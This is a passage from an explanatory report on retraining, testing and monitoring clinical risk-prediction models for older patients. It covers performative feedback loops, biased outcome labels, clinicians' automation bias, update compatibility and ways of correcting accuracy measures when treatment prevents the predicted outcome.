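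They also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it to choose treatment, it has not improved anyone's outcome. Either doctors still treat the same patients they would have treated without it, or the changes they made had no effect. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours but only 30% survive, so the harm shows up as poor calibration. With real data, a small benefit or harm could easily fall within the margin of error, so good calibration after release doesn't prove that a score is useless.

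In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms*, the surgeon Ewen Harrison gives a hypothetical example closer to the care of older people. A hospital predicts recovery after knee replacement from age, weight, fitness and other illnesses. Intensive rehabilitation is scarce, so the hospital reserves it for patients with the best predicted recovery. The others get less physiotherapy and recover slowly, which seems to confirm the predictions.

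### Performative prediction in one formula

Researchers in machine learning study these loops under the name of performative prediction, meaning prediction that can change what it predicts. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, survey the field, which dates from 2020. Its central formula is:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z is drawn from D(θ)

Here θ is the model's settings, z is one patient's data and outcome, ℓ is the size of the model's error for that patient, and E is the average. D(θ) is the distribution of patients and outcomes that results from using the model. PR, the performative risk, is therefore the model's average error on data that its use has helped to create. In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a fixed distribution. In this formula, θ appears twice because changing the model changes the outcomes as well as the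 predictions.

Repeated retraining may produce a stable model, one that fits the data produced by its own use better than any other model would. In the comfort-care example, predicting a 44% risk for the flagged patients is stable as long as doctors keep moving half of them to comfort care. Further retraining would leave that prediction unchanged, even though 28 people in every 1,000 would die needlessly.

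In this theory, an optimal model has the lowest performative risk of any model. Patients may still do badly under it, because the loss ℓ usually measures only prediction error. If doctors stopped treating everyone a model flagged as likely to die, and nearly all of them died, the model's error for those patients would be close to zero.

### Repairing the training data

The simplest remedy is to leave out the patients whose outcomes the model may have changed. Adam and colleagues tried three ways of doing this:

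- drop every new patient whom the model had flagged
- drop patients with a "died" label at random until the share of deaths returns to its earlier level
- drop the flagged patients about whom the model was least confident

Dropping every flagged patient worked best, and came close to removing exactly the false labels. Random dropping did nearly as well, and dropping the least confident predictions did worst. But dropping flagged patients improved the AUC in these data even without a feedback loop, so part of the benefit may not carry over to other hospitals. Dropping flagged patients also removes most of the patients who die, which leaves the next model with few new examples of the outcome it predicts.

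Vaid and colleagues tested a narrower version that dropped only patients whose doctors had acted on the prediction. They also tried keeping those patients and adding a marker for the doctors' action. For the retrained model, both remedies recovered most of the loss in a measure based on positive predictive value, but not the loss in specificity. For the linked mortality model, they helped somewhat when few warnings had prevented the outcome and made no noticeable difference when many had.

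Models also tended to rely too heavily on the marker and then did worse on new patients. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) explains that adding treatment as a predictor can make a model's errors worse. Doctors treat sicker patients, so a model may learn that treatment goes with a higher risk, and then predict even more bad outcomes in the patients whom treatment has protected.

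Both remedies that Vaid and colleagues propose require a record of which predictions doctors acted on. Without one, a developer would have to drop everyone the model had flagged. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid urges health systems to start tracking patients affected by predictions. The "care that followed" entry in Mrs Harding's record would do this.

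Overrides are especially valuable in a self-confirming loop because when doctors treat patients despite a forecast of death, the outcomes can show whether the forecast was too pessimistic. In the comfort-care example, 100 flagged patients still had full treatment and 30 of them died, which gives the correct risk of 30%. The estimate is correct only because the doctors chose those patients at random. Real doctors would probably keep treating the patients who looked strongest, whose death rate would understate the risk for flagged patients as a whole. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests learning from patients treated despite a poor prediction, and giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced.

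A more reliable method is for developers to calculate no score for a randomly chosen set of patients, then train the update only on this holdout set. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) proposed the idea and noted the ethical problem that these patients lose any benefit of the score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues add that it is not enough to use patients who had a score but no treatment, because doctors usually have a reason for leaving someone untreated.

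Holding patients out can lead to avoidable deaths. Suppose the hospital in the self-defeating example holds out 100 of its 1,000 patients. About ten of them will die, including three whom the extra care would have saved. Ten deaths are far too few to train a model on, so the hospital would have to continue the holdout for years or hold out more people.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that holding no one out can be worse, because a badly updated score then gives everyone inaccurate predictions. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the total cost of a well-chosen holdout set grows only with the two-thirds power of the population. If the population is eight times as large, the cost is four times as large, whereas with ordinary retraining it would be eight times as large. The case for a holdout set is therefore much stronger for a national score than for one hospital's.

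Developers can also train a model to predict whether a patient would die with a particular treatment or without it, rather than just whether the patient will die. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend this approach, known as prediction under intervention. It ideally uses data from randomised trials. With ordinary records, it works only if developers have measured everything that affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome, which they rarely have for frail older patients.

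### Do these loops occur in practice?

So far, the evidence that retraining reinforces a model's own errors comes from simulations, proofs and invented examples, and neither of the two large simulations was limited to older people. However, there is good evidence that treatment can make a dangerous pattern look safe. Adam and colleagues cite a well-known model of death from pneumonia, which learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk than others. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals had treated these patients more intensively. *Predicting acute kidney injury at hospital re-entry* gives the same case as an example of treatment changing the labels. No model was guiding these patients' care, so the case shows that treatment can distort the data a model learns from, but not that a model's own predictions can cause the distortion.

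A feedback loop also can form only if the score changes care enough to alter outcomes, and deployed scores vary greatly in how much they change care. In the Maastricht emergency trial, doctors almost never changed a treatment plan after seeing the score, so retraining on those patients would carry almost no risk of a loop.

*Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care* reports a randomised trial in 32 Welsh general practices with 230,099 patients, not all of them older. Introducing a tool that predicted emergency admissions raised those admissions by 1% and outpatient visits by 5%. A 1% rise across the whole population would hardly affect a retrained model, but the rise could have been much larger among the patients with the highest scores.

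The CONCERN trial found a much bigger difference, with a clearly lower death rate on wards that used the nurse-based warning score. Developers who retrained the score only on data from those wards might seriously underestimate the risk of death. The comparison wards could serve as a ready-made holdout set.

A loop can be hard to recognise from a model's accuracy alone. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention a widely used sepsis model that did poorly in an outside evaluation. The model may have been unsuited to the new hospital, or doctors may have acted on its alerts and prevented some of the outcomes it predicted.

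Scotland's SPARRA score is the clearest national example of this problem. Public Health Scotland calculates it every month for almost the whole population to predict emergency admission within a year. Version 3, introduced in 2012–13, has a separate model for people over 75. Liley, Bohner and colleagues built version 4 using records of about 4.8 million people from 2013 to 2018 (*Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, 2024). GPs could already see version 3 scores during those years.

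Suppose high scores had led GPs to follow up more closely with patients who had a certain risk factor, and this had kept some of them out of hospital. The factor would look less dangerous in the new data, so version 4 would underestimate those patients' risk, and GPs might stop the follow-up that had been protecting them. Liley and colleagues describe this as a potential hazard but do not measure how far it had already happened.

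Their practical solution is to show GPs whichever of the two scores is higher. This slightly reduces the AUC and worsens calibration, but it prevents a patient whom version 3 rated as high-risk from dropping off the list just because earlier care worked. The same rule would be dangerous for a mortality score that leads doctors to withhold treatment, because it would always select the more pessimistic forecast.

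Retraining less often would also help. Liley and colleagues trained a test model once, with a cut-off date of May 2014, and found that it predicted admissions essentially as well for patients scored in 2017 as for those scored in 2015. The scores still had to be recalculated regularly as patients' health changed, but that doesn't require a new model.

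## How can retraining reinforce clinicians' biases?

In the feedback loops described so far, the error began with the model, but it can also begin with people. If doctors tend to attribute breathlessness in very old patients to age, fewer of those patients get a heart scan and a diagnosis. A model trained on diagnoses will then underestimate how often they have heart disease. Bias can also enter through the outcome that developers choose to predict, and through clinicians' overrides when developers use them as training data.

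### Patients nobody tests

Suppose some GP practices look after 1,000 people over 80 who live at home and 1,000 who live in care homes. In each group, 200 have undiagnosed heart failure. GPs order scans for 400 of the people at home but only 200 of the residents, because they more often attribute residents' breathlessness to age. If they pick people at random within each group, the scans find 80 cases at home and 40 in the care homes. A model trained on these diagnoses will estimate a risk of 8% for people at home and 4% for residents, although the true rate is 20% in both groups.

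Whether the false gap persists or widens depends on how the GPs use the scores. If they divide the next year's 600 scans in proportion to predicted risk, people at home again get 400 and residents get 200, so the gap persists. If they favour the higher-scoring group more strongly, giving 480 scans to people at home and 120 to residents, they find 96 cases in the first group and 24 in the second. The next version of the model then predicts risks of 9.6% and 2.4%.

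*Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* simulates loops of this kind. When doctors diagnose severe cases more readily than mild ones, a disease comes to look rarer and more uniform than it is. Unequal diagnosis rates between groups can also widen gaps in how soon patients get treatment. The cases are simulated, so they show that such a loop is possible but not how often one occurs.

The Yale study of real older patients found that more than half of those whom experts judged to have dementia had no diagnosis code for it, but it did not establish why. Some doctors may have put forgetfulness down to age, others may have suspected dementia without coding it, and some patients may have declined an assessment.

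In the heart failure example, one in five scans finds a case in each group, which would reveal the mistake. In practice, GPs would probably scan only the most breathless residents, so the rate among those scanned would overstate the rate among all residents. A more reliable check is to assess a random sample from each group, including people whom no one suspects of being ill.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

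The best-known study to measure bias in an outcome label concerns race, not age. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that helped a large American hospital choose patients for care management. The data came from 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients between 2013 and 2015. Their average age was about 51, and 29% were on Medicare. The hospital automatically selected patients in the top 3% of scores and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

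The algorithm did not use race. Its developers had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, and it did this about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But at the score needed for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

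The two findings are compatible because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' costs were $1,801 a year lower on average. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understated Black patients' needs. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including barriers to care, discrimination and lower trust in doctors.

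To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This headline figure describes an ideal swap, not the result of retraining a model. To test retraining, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on different labels. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

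| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and admissions) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. That group accounted for somewhat less of the total cost but more of the illness.

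The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. With a new label that combined health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

A count of chronic conditions is also a biased label, because it includes only diagnosed conditions. For older patients, it would reproduce the gap in dementia diagnoses. Emergency admission is a flawed label for a different reason, which is that care home residents who have agreed a plan to stay out of hospital may have few admissions but still be very ill.

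The case also shows that a subgroup audit, which checks a model separately for each group of patients, can miss a bias. This algorithm would have passed an audit that compared predicted with actual costs. The researchers found the problem because they compared the scores with patients' illness, which the developers had not trained the algorithm to predict.

Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the figure to 26.9%. The patients who joined had 3.3% of all active chronic conditions, compared with 3.4% under random selection.

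A model retrained on who joined would therefore have kept most of the bias, and might have added a second one. Eligibility depended partly on living outside a nursing home. Unless developers accounted for this rule, the model would predict that nursing home residents hardly ever need a care manager.

### Why did Oregon's clinicians raise Black patients' scores?

Clinicians in the Oregon study raised Black patients' scores more often than white patients' (odds ratio 1.26), even after adjustment for age, number of medicines and several signs of illness. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.02 to 1.55, so the true difference could be very small or quite large.

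The clinicians may have been responding to real need. The Epic score relied on past hospital use and recorded diagnoses, which would understate the risk of patients who had struggled to get care. In the following year, 20.3% of Black patients had an emergency visit, compared with 14.4% of white patients. But Black patients may also have started with higher scores. Ricci and colleagues do not report visit rates for Black and white patients with the same starting score, which would help show whether the score understated Black patients' risk.

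The clinicians said they saw patients who managed their own health well as lower-risk, a judgement that stereotypes can easily bias. A clinician could also be right that a score was too low but raise it for a bad reason. In Oregon, a raised score could bring a patient extra help, but raising a mortality score the same way could do harm if it leads doctors to withhold treatment.

The paper is inconsistent about whether the adjustments include racial bias. It says that this is unclear, but also that the results suggest clinicians "are not displaying harmful bias". The second statement is based on the scores' performance among the 1,308 Black patients, where the adjustments made no statistically significant difference. Only seven of these patients died, so the rise in sensitivity for death from 57% to 71% is due to one patient.

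The AUC among Black patients measures only how well the score ranks them against one another, so even a much larger sample would not have solved the problem. If clinicians had raised every Black patient's score by one category for no reason, the ranking and the AUC would hardly have changed. An audit has to compare event rates between groups at the same score, before and after clinicians adjust it.

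Age needs the same check. Patients aged 65 and over were much more likely than young adults to have their scores raised, and 22.7% of them had an emergency visit, compared with 10.2% of those aged 18 to 35. This suggests the clinicians were right to consider age, but not that they gave it the right weight.

Until a service has done such an audit, retraining on patients' outcomes is safer than retraining on the adjusted scores. Removing race or age from the inputs would not be enough to prevent bias, since the cost algorithm was biased even though it did not use race.

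### How far can a wrong score sway a clinician?

Clinicians' judgements can also carry bias from the model. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment in which 457 hospital clinicians assessed real cases of respiratory failure. Without AI help, they were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on.

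The researchers also showed clinicians deliberately biased models, including one that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. These models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. The heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density, but did not help clinicians regain the lost accuracy.

In a real hospital, some of those wrong diagnoses would enter patients' records. A model retrained on the records would learn to treat being over 80 as a predictor of pneumonia, and testing it against the recorded diagnoses would appear to confirm the original bias.

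Experience only partly protects clinicians from following wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists read 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The system was simulated and often wrong, so the drop could be much smaller in practice.

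Training clinicians to use AI does not remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician reports a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. They could consult ChatGPT about six invented cases, and those who received suggestions with deliberate errors did significantly worse.

Other experiments have found smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study that recorded decisions before and after AI advice, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 among students. Correct advice raised it by 13.4 points. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI. In about 7% of cases, wrong advice overturned a correct estimate. Some of these reversals may be ordinary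 inconsistency, because experts do not always give the same answer when they see an image twice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size of automation bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the decision.

For numerical estimates, researchers use a measure called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

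A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. People typically move about 30% of the way towards advice. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Pálfi and colleagues in which GPs estimating cancer risk moved about 54% of the way towards an algorithm's figure.

If a GP and a model are about equally accurate and make independent errors, it is sensible for the GP to settle on a figure halfway between the two estimates, and doing so may well help the patient. But developers should not treat that figure as a separate opinion, because it partly reflects the model's estimate.

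A study of cancer prognosis shows how easily researchers can mistake a prediction's influence on doctors for an improvement in their accuracy. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) asked 51 oncologists to estimate the survival of three invented patients with lung cancer, aged 60 to 65, before and after seeing a prediction. The share of accurate estimates rose by 20.9 percentage points from 54.9%. But when the prediction gave a range in months, the researchers had centred it on the figure they counted as correct, so any doctor who copied it would have scored well. Predictions that only compared the patient with the doctor's other patients made almost no difference to accuracy.

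The oncologists' recommendations on palliative care and advance care planning also barely changed. A log of only those decisions would not have shown the model's influence on their estimates.

### When agreement rises and accuracy falls

Mrs Harding's GP estimates her risk of emergency admission at 20%, and the model predicts 40%. If the GP moves 54% of the way towards the model, the GP's final estimate is about 31%. A developer who treats 31% and 40% as separate opinions and averages them gets about 35%, whereas the average of the two independent estimates, 20% and 40%, is 30%. The model's prediction has a weight of 77% in the developer's average instead of 50%, because the GP's final estimate already includes it.

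Retraining on these final estimates makes the problem worse. Suppose GPs would independently estimate a 20% risk for many patients like Mrs Harding, the true risk is 30%, and each new version of the model learns to reproduce the GPs' most recent final estimates.

| Version | Model's prediction | GPs' estimate after seeing it | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 30.8% | 9.2 |
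| 2 | 30.8% | 25.8% | 5.0 |
| 3 | 25.8% | 23.1% | 2.7 |
| 4 | 23.1% | 21.7% | 1.4 |

The second version happens to be nearly right, but the predictions of later versions move towards the GPs' original 20% and increasingly underestimate the risk. The gap between the model and the GPs keeps shrinking, which a manager could easily mistake for progress. Retraining on actual admissions would bring the prediction to about 30%, provided the scores had not changed the patients' care.

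This is another reason for clinicians to record their own estimate before they see the score. The model can still help them if they do. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors used AI for either a first or a second opinion on a diagnosis. Both improved performance compared with conventional resources. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting how often correct decisions became wrong and wrong ones became correct.

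If a GP has used the model for years and learned what scores it tends to give, even an estimate made before the score appears is not fully independent. A service can therefore ask a clinician who doesn't use the model to review a sample of patients. Outcomes are a better test where they are available, because GPs and reviewers may make the same mistakes.

Clinicians who accept nearly every recommendation also distort the training data. Singh and colleagues warn that in a system's first months, before patients' outcomes are known, an unthinking acceptance counts as much as a considered one and pushes the model towards what it already recommends. They suggest making small updates at first and looking for clinicians whose responses hardly vary.

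### When the best clinicians share a bias

Giving more weight to skilled clinicians can reinforce a bias they share. In the earlier vote among 50 clinicians on a heart failure drug, however, giving extra weight to the 15 most capable protected the drug from suppression bias.

Now suppose that the drug would also help patients over 85, but the 15 capable clinicians trained at the same hospital, where they learned not to start it at that age. They reject the recommendation, and the other 35 accept it. The vote favors the drug by 35 to 15 with equal weights, but goes against it by 69 to 63 with the weights that led to its acceptance before (a β1/β0 ratio of 4).

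Singh and colleagues call this amplification bias and accept that their method does not prevent it. The model would appear to perform well by its own measures, because it would predict the decisions of the most trusted clinicians very well. Singh and colleagues recommend comparing the model with guidelines, other sites and patients' outcomes.

None of these checks is perfect. A guideline may not suit very frail patients, and doctors at other sites may have learned the same habit. An independent reviewer should at least come from a different hospital, since a colleague of the 15 clinicians would probably agree with them.

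### Recommendations that disappear

Once the software stops recommending the drug for patients over 85, clinicians have no such recommendations to accept or reject, so their overrides cannot correct the model if it was wrong. Singh and colleagues call this the no-self-correction problem.

In one example, clinicians at an organisation have learned to refer too few patients to cardiologists. They reject the software's referral advice, so the software gives it less often. Some patients who need a cardiologist then get worse, but their records don't link the deterioration to the missing advice. The model appears successful by the usual measures because clinicians rarely override it and its advice is consistent with their decisions.

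Risk scores can fail in the same way. Suppose retraining lowers the predicted risk of emergency admission for 200 care home residents to 5%, when their real risk is 20%. None reaches the threshold for a flag, so their GPs have no flag to dispute. Over the next year, 40 go into hospital instead of the predicted ten. In a population of many thousands, 30 unexpected admissions might hardly affect the model's overall calibration, but they would be obvious if someone checked care home residents separately. That check wouldn't take up clinicians' time, because the hospital records admissions anyway.

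Some needs never appear in admissions data, so clinicians should also review a few unflagged patients. A practice could mix their records with those of flagged patients and hide the scores, so the GP doesn't know which are which. A purely random sample would contain few patients with problems, so it makes sense to include extra people from groups the model may have misjudged, such as care home residents and the over-85s. For treatment advice, Singh and colleagues propose occasionally bringing back recommendations that the model now ranks low, and tracking those it has stopped making.

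## How can an updated model be tested and monitored?

Some faults in an update appear only when it runs on live records or when clinicians start to use it, so developers need to test it in stages. Suppose the developers of Mrs Harding's admission model have retrained version 2.3 on newer data and want to replace it with the retrained model, version 2.4.

| Stage | What happens | What it can detect | What it can miss |
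|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | Both versions score the same past patients, none of whom were in the training data | Worse ranking, poor calibration, errors in one group such as care home residents | Inputs that arrive too late in real use |
| Silent run | Both versions run on live records, but GPs see only 2.3 | Missing inputs, a jump in the number of flags | How GPs will react |
| Staged release | A few practices switch to 2.4 first, ideally chosen at random | Changes in overrides, workload and care | Rare or slow harms |
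| Monitoring | Every practice uses 2.4, and developers track inputs, flags and outcomes | Gradual deterioration | Whether the model or the care has changed |

If a later stage goes badly, the practices return to version 2.3, which is called a rollback.

*Operationalizing a real-time scoring model to predict fall risk among older adults* (Engstrom, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022) describes a University of Wisconsin model that predicts falls in the six months after an emergency department visit. On data from 9,687 past visits, the candidate models had AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78. But those data included diagnosis codes that coders add several days after a visit, so a live model could not use them. The team switched to a simpler model with 15 inputs, including age, weight, dementia and past falls. Its AUC in the hospital's reporting database was 0.69. This was a first release, but an update that adds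 new inputs could also depend on data that are not available in live use.

The Wisconsin team set the threshold to flag as many patients as the local falls clinic could take each week. A silent run would show whether an update will double the number of flagged patients.

A silent run can also make the new model look better than it is, because GPs are still acting on the old one. Suppose versions 2.3 and 2.4 each flag 100 patients whom the other does not, and all 200 have a 30% risk of admission without extra care. GPs give extra care only to the patients flagged by version 2.3, which halves their risk. Fifteen of those patients are admitted, compared with 30 of those flagged by version 2.4. The new version seems twice as accurate, although the two are equally good.

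A practice can roll back an update only if it has kept the old version, its threshold and its data feeds working. A rollback can't undo care patients have already received. Overrides recorded under the withdrawn version also need a label so that nobody later mistakes them for responses to the restored one. Davis and colleagues point out that health systems have little guidance on when to pause a failing model, so it makes sense to agree on the triggers before release. They also recommend telling clinicians about every update. An American surgical risk calculator, for example, displays a banner with a description of recent changes and a request to report concerns.

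### Why a more accurate update can still cause mistakes

Clinicians learn from experience where a model is reliable. A GP who has found version 2.3 dependable for patients with heart failure may stop double-checking those patients' scores. If version 2.4 is better overall but worse for heart failure, the GP may miss high-risk patients whom the old version would have flagged.

Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, propose a way to measure this risk. They take every pair of patients in which one had the outcome and the other did not, as for the AUC, and calculate:

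rank-based compatibility = pairs both versions rank correctly / pairs the old version ranks correctly

A value of 1 means the update keeps every correct ranking, and 0 means it keeps none. In this invented example, patient B has heart failure.

| Patient | Admitted within a year? | Version 2.3 | Version 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 50% | 50% |
| B | Yes | 40% | 25% |
| C | Yes | 15% | 45% |
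| D | No | 35% | 35% |
| E | No | 30% | 30% |
| F | No | 20% | 20% |
| G | No | 10% | 10% |

There are 3 × 4 = 12 pairs. Version 2.3 ranks nine correctly, an AUC of 0.75. It wrongly ranks C below D, E and F. Version 2.4 corrects all three mistakes but now ranks B below D and E, so it ranks ten pairs correctly, an AUC of 0.83. Of the nine pairs that version 2.3 ranked correctly, version 2.4 keeps seven, so the compatibility is 7/9, or 0.78. That is the lowest value possible with these two AUCs, because both of version 2.4's mistakes are on pairs that version 2.3 ranked correctly. At the practice's threshold of 30%, patient B also loses the flag.

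An older measure, backwards trust compatibility, counts patients instead of pairs. It is the share of patients classified correctly by the old version that the new version also classifies correctly. Here it would be 3/4 at a threshold of 30% and 5/6 at 38%. Ötles and colleagues suggest using this measure for alerts that fire at a fixed threshold, and their own measure when clinicians use a model to rank patients.

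The researchers tested their measure on models that predicted death in hospital, using data from 8,577 intensive care patients, not specifically older ones. For each of 40 random splits of the data, they trained an original model on 1,000 patients and updates on 5,000 others, then compared the versions on the remaining 2,577. They produced 150 ordinary updates per split and chose the best, and also trained updates with an extra penalty for reversing the original model's correct rankings.

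When Ötles and colleagues gave accuracy and compatibility equal weight, the ordinary updates had an average compatibility of 0.947 and the penalised ones 0.966, so the penalty cut the share of correct rankings lost from 5.3% to 3.4%. The AUC fell by 0.009 (95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.030 to a rise of 0.011). They treat this as no loss of accuracy, but a small loss is quite possible. Of the 121 combinations of weights they tried, 57 improved compatibility without a statistically significant fall in AUC.

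No clinicians took part, so the experiments do not show whether higher compatibility prevents mistakes or how much compatibility is enough. The measure also relies on recorded outcomes, so a forecast of death that helped bring about the death would count as a correct ranking, and an update would score better for repeating it. Before releasing an update, a practice could also ask GPs to review the patients whose scores would drop most.

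### What changes first in live use

A model's performance can deteriorate after release even if nobody changes the model. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical AI systems for 18 to 24 months, none of them specific to older patients. One predicted transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. Its AUC was 0.82 before release and 0.81 in the first six months after release, while its calibration slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88. After those six months, the AUC was 0.78 and the slope was 0.71. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. Monitoring only the AUC would have revealed little of this deterioration in the first six months.

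The falls in calibration were associated much more with missing and late inputs, such as blood results that had not arrived when the model ran, than with changes in patients' demographics. A hospital can measure missing inputs immediately, but Mrs Harding's practice has to wait a year to find out whether a prediction of admission was right.

In the two systems that recorded how often clinicians acknowledged or overrode alerts, changes in these rates were only weakly related to calibration, and the results were compatible with no relationship. Override rates may therefore be a poor early warning of drift, although the reasons clinicians give for overriding alerts can still help identify a fault.

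Kopanitsa's calibration analysis did not include the treatment patients received after they were scored. The model for intensive care transfers increasingly overestimated their number, as it would if ward staff were acting on its warnings and preventing some transfers.

### Monitoring a model when treatment prevents the outcome

Davis and colleagues had the same difficulty at Vanderbilt with LACE+, a model that predicts readmission. In the last year of their study, readmissions seemed to be falling relative to the number predicted. The hospital might have become better at preventing readmissions, or the predictions might have become too high.

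The distortion can be very large. Ansari and colleagues ran a simulation using a real model that predicts deterioration in hospital. They varied the proportion of flagged patients who received extra treatment and the proportion of bad outcomes that this treatment prevented. As both approached 100%, the measured AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although the model had not changed.

**Withholding scores.** The most direct solution is to hide some patients' scores from clinicians and measure the model's accuracy on those patients. This group is like the holdout set described earlier for retraining, except that developers still calculate the scores. The method requires few assumptions, but clinicians must have no other way to see the scores, and the group must be large enough to give a precise estimate. If ten held-out patients die and the model had flagged six of them, its estimated sensitivity is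 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 26% to 88%.

Patients in the holdout set lose any benefit of the score, and Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that using such a set appears ethically tenuous. Ansari and colleagues add that it becomes harder to justify once a score is part of standard care. But if nobody has shown that acting on the score helps, patients lose little by going without it, and the trial may be the best way to find out whether it does.

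**Adjusting for the effect of treatment.** Ansari and colleagues propose giving everyone the score and estimating what would have happened without it. The method works in three steps:

1. Estimate how much the treatment changes the risk of the outcome among the patients who receive it.
2. Multiply that effect by the share of patients treated after the model's release, and subtract the same calculation for the period before release. The result is the model's effect on the overall rate of the outcome.
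3. Use this to correct the accuracy measures. For example, the corrected positive predictive value is the observed value minus the model's effect divided by the share of patients flagged.

In the earlier example of a self-defeating prediction, extra care cut deaths among 200 flagged patients from 60 to 30, lowering their risk by 15 percentage points. If all 200 received this care and nobody had before, using the model lowered overall mortality by 3 percentage points, because flagged patients were 20% of all patients. The observed positive predictive value was 15%. Correcting for the extra care gives 15% + 3% / 0.2 = 30%, the share of flagged patients who would have died without it.

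Ansari and colleagues tested the method on a million simulated patients and 100 simulated clinicians. When the model raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, the observed sensitivity was off by about 40% and the positive predictive value by about 65%. The corrected values stayed close to the true values, including when a new blood marker also led to more treatment.

The method depends on an accurate estimate of how much the extra care lowers risk. If clinicians give that care to the patients who look sickest, for reasons that are not in the record, it will seem less effective than it is. Suppose it seems to lower risk by only 5 points instead of 15. The corrected positive predictive value is then 20%, and a good model still looks poor. The simulation did not test this problem properly, because its clinicians gave no weight to facts that only they could see. Real clinicians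 often use such facts, which is one reason they override scores.

The method also assumes that a model changes care only by flagging patients. But a GP who sees unflagged patients' scores may worry less about those with low scores. So far, the method handles only yes-or-no outcomes and one prediction per patient. It raises less ethical concern because no patient has to go without a score, but patients could still suffer if the hospital trusts a wrong correction.

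**Randomising the predictions.** Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, ask the narrower question of whether predictions change outcomes at all. Their test takes place before developers train or release a model. A computer randomly assigns each case a prediction of "high risk" or "low risk", and the researchers compare outcomes in the two groups. Because the predictions are random, any difference beyond chance must come from how people respond to them.

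They give a formula for the number of patients needed in each group:

N = 3.84 × [2(*a* + *b*) − (*a* + *b*)²] / [2(*a* − *b*)²]

Here *a* and *b* are the rates of the outcome in the two groups, and 3.84 is the usual cut-off for statistical significance. Suppose 10% of patients labelled low-risk die, but extra care lowers the death rate among those labelled high-risk to 7%. N is then about 660. With that many patients, the expected result lies exactly on the cut-off, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 1,350 patients in each group.

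There may be too few patients for the test to detect a small effect. It can also miss an effect that helps some patients and harms others, because the benefits and harms may cancel out. Gower-Winter and Krempl tried the test on simulated effects and on records from a fashion website that had placed items on the page at random, but not in live care.

A hospital probably could not use the test ethically for a serious outcome. The test requires doctors to act on random labels as though they were real, so some would reassure a patient who is in danger or treat one who doesn't need it. Withholding a score is less harmful because it doesn't distort the doctor's own judgement. The test might be acceptable where the label only decides who gets one of a few places in a falls-prevention class and a lottery would be a fair way to allocate them.

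### Does acting on the scores help older patients?

An update can pass all of these tests and still fail to help patients. The largest relevant trial is PRISMATIC, the Welsh trial mentioned earlier from *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care*. Its tool, PRISM, uses 37 variables to predict emergency admission within a year. Practices started using PRISM in random order, so the researchers could compare practices with and without it while allowing for changes over time.

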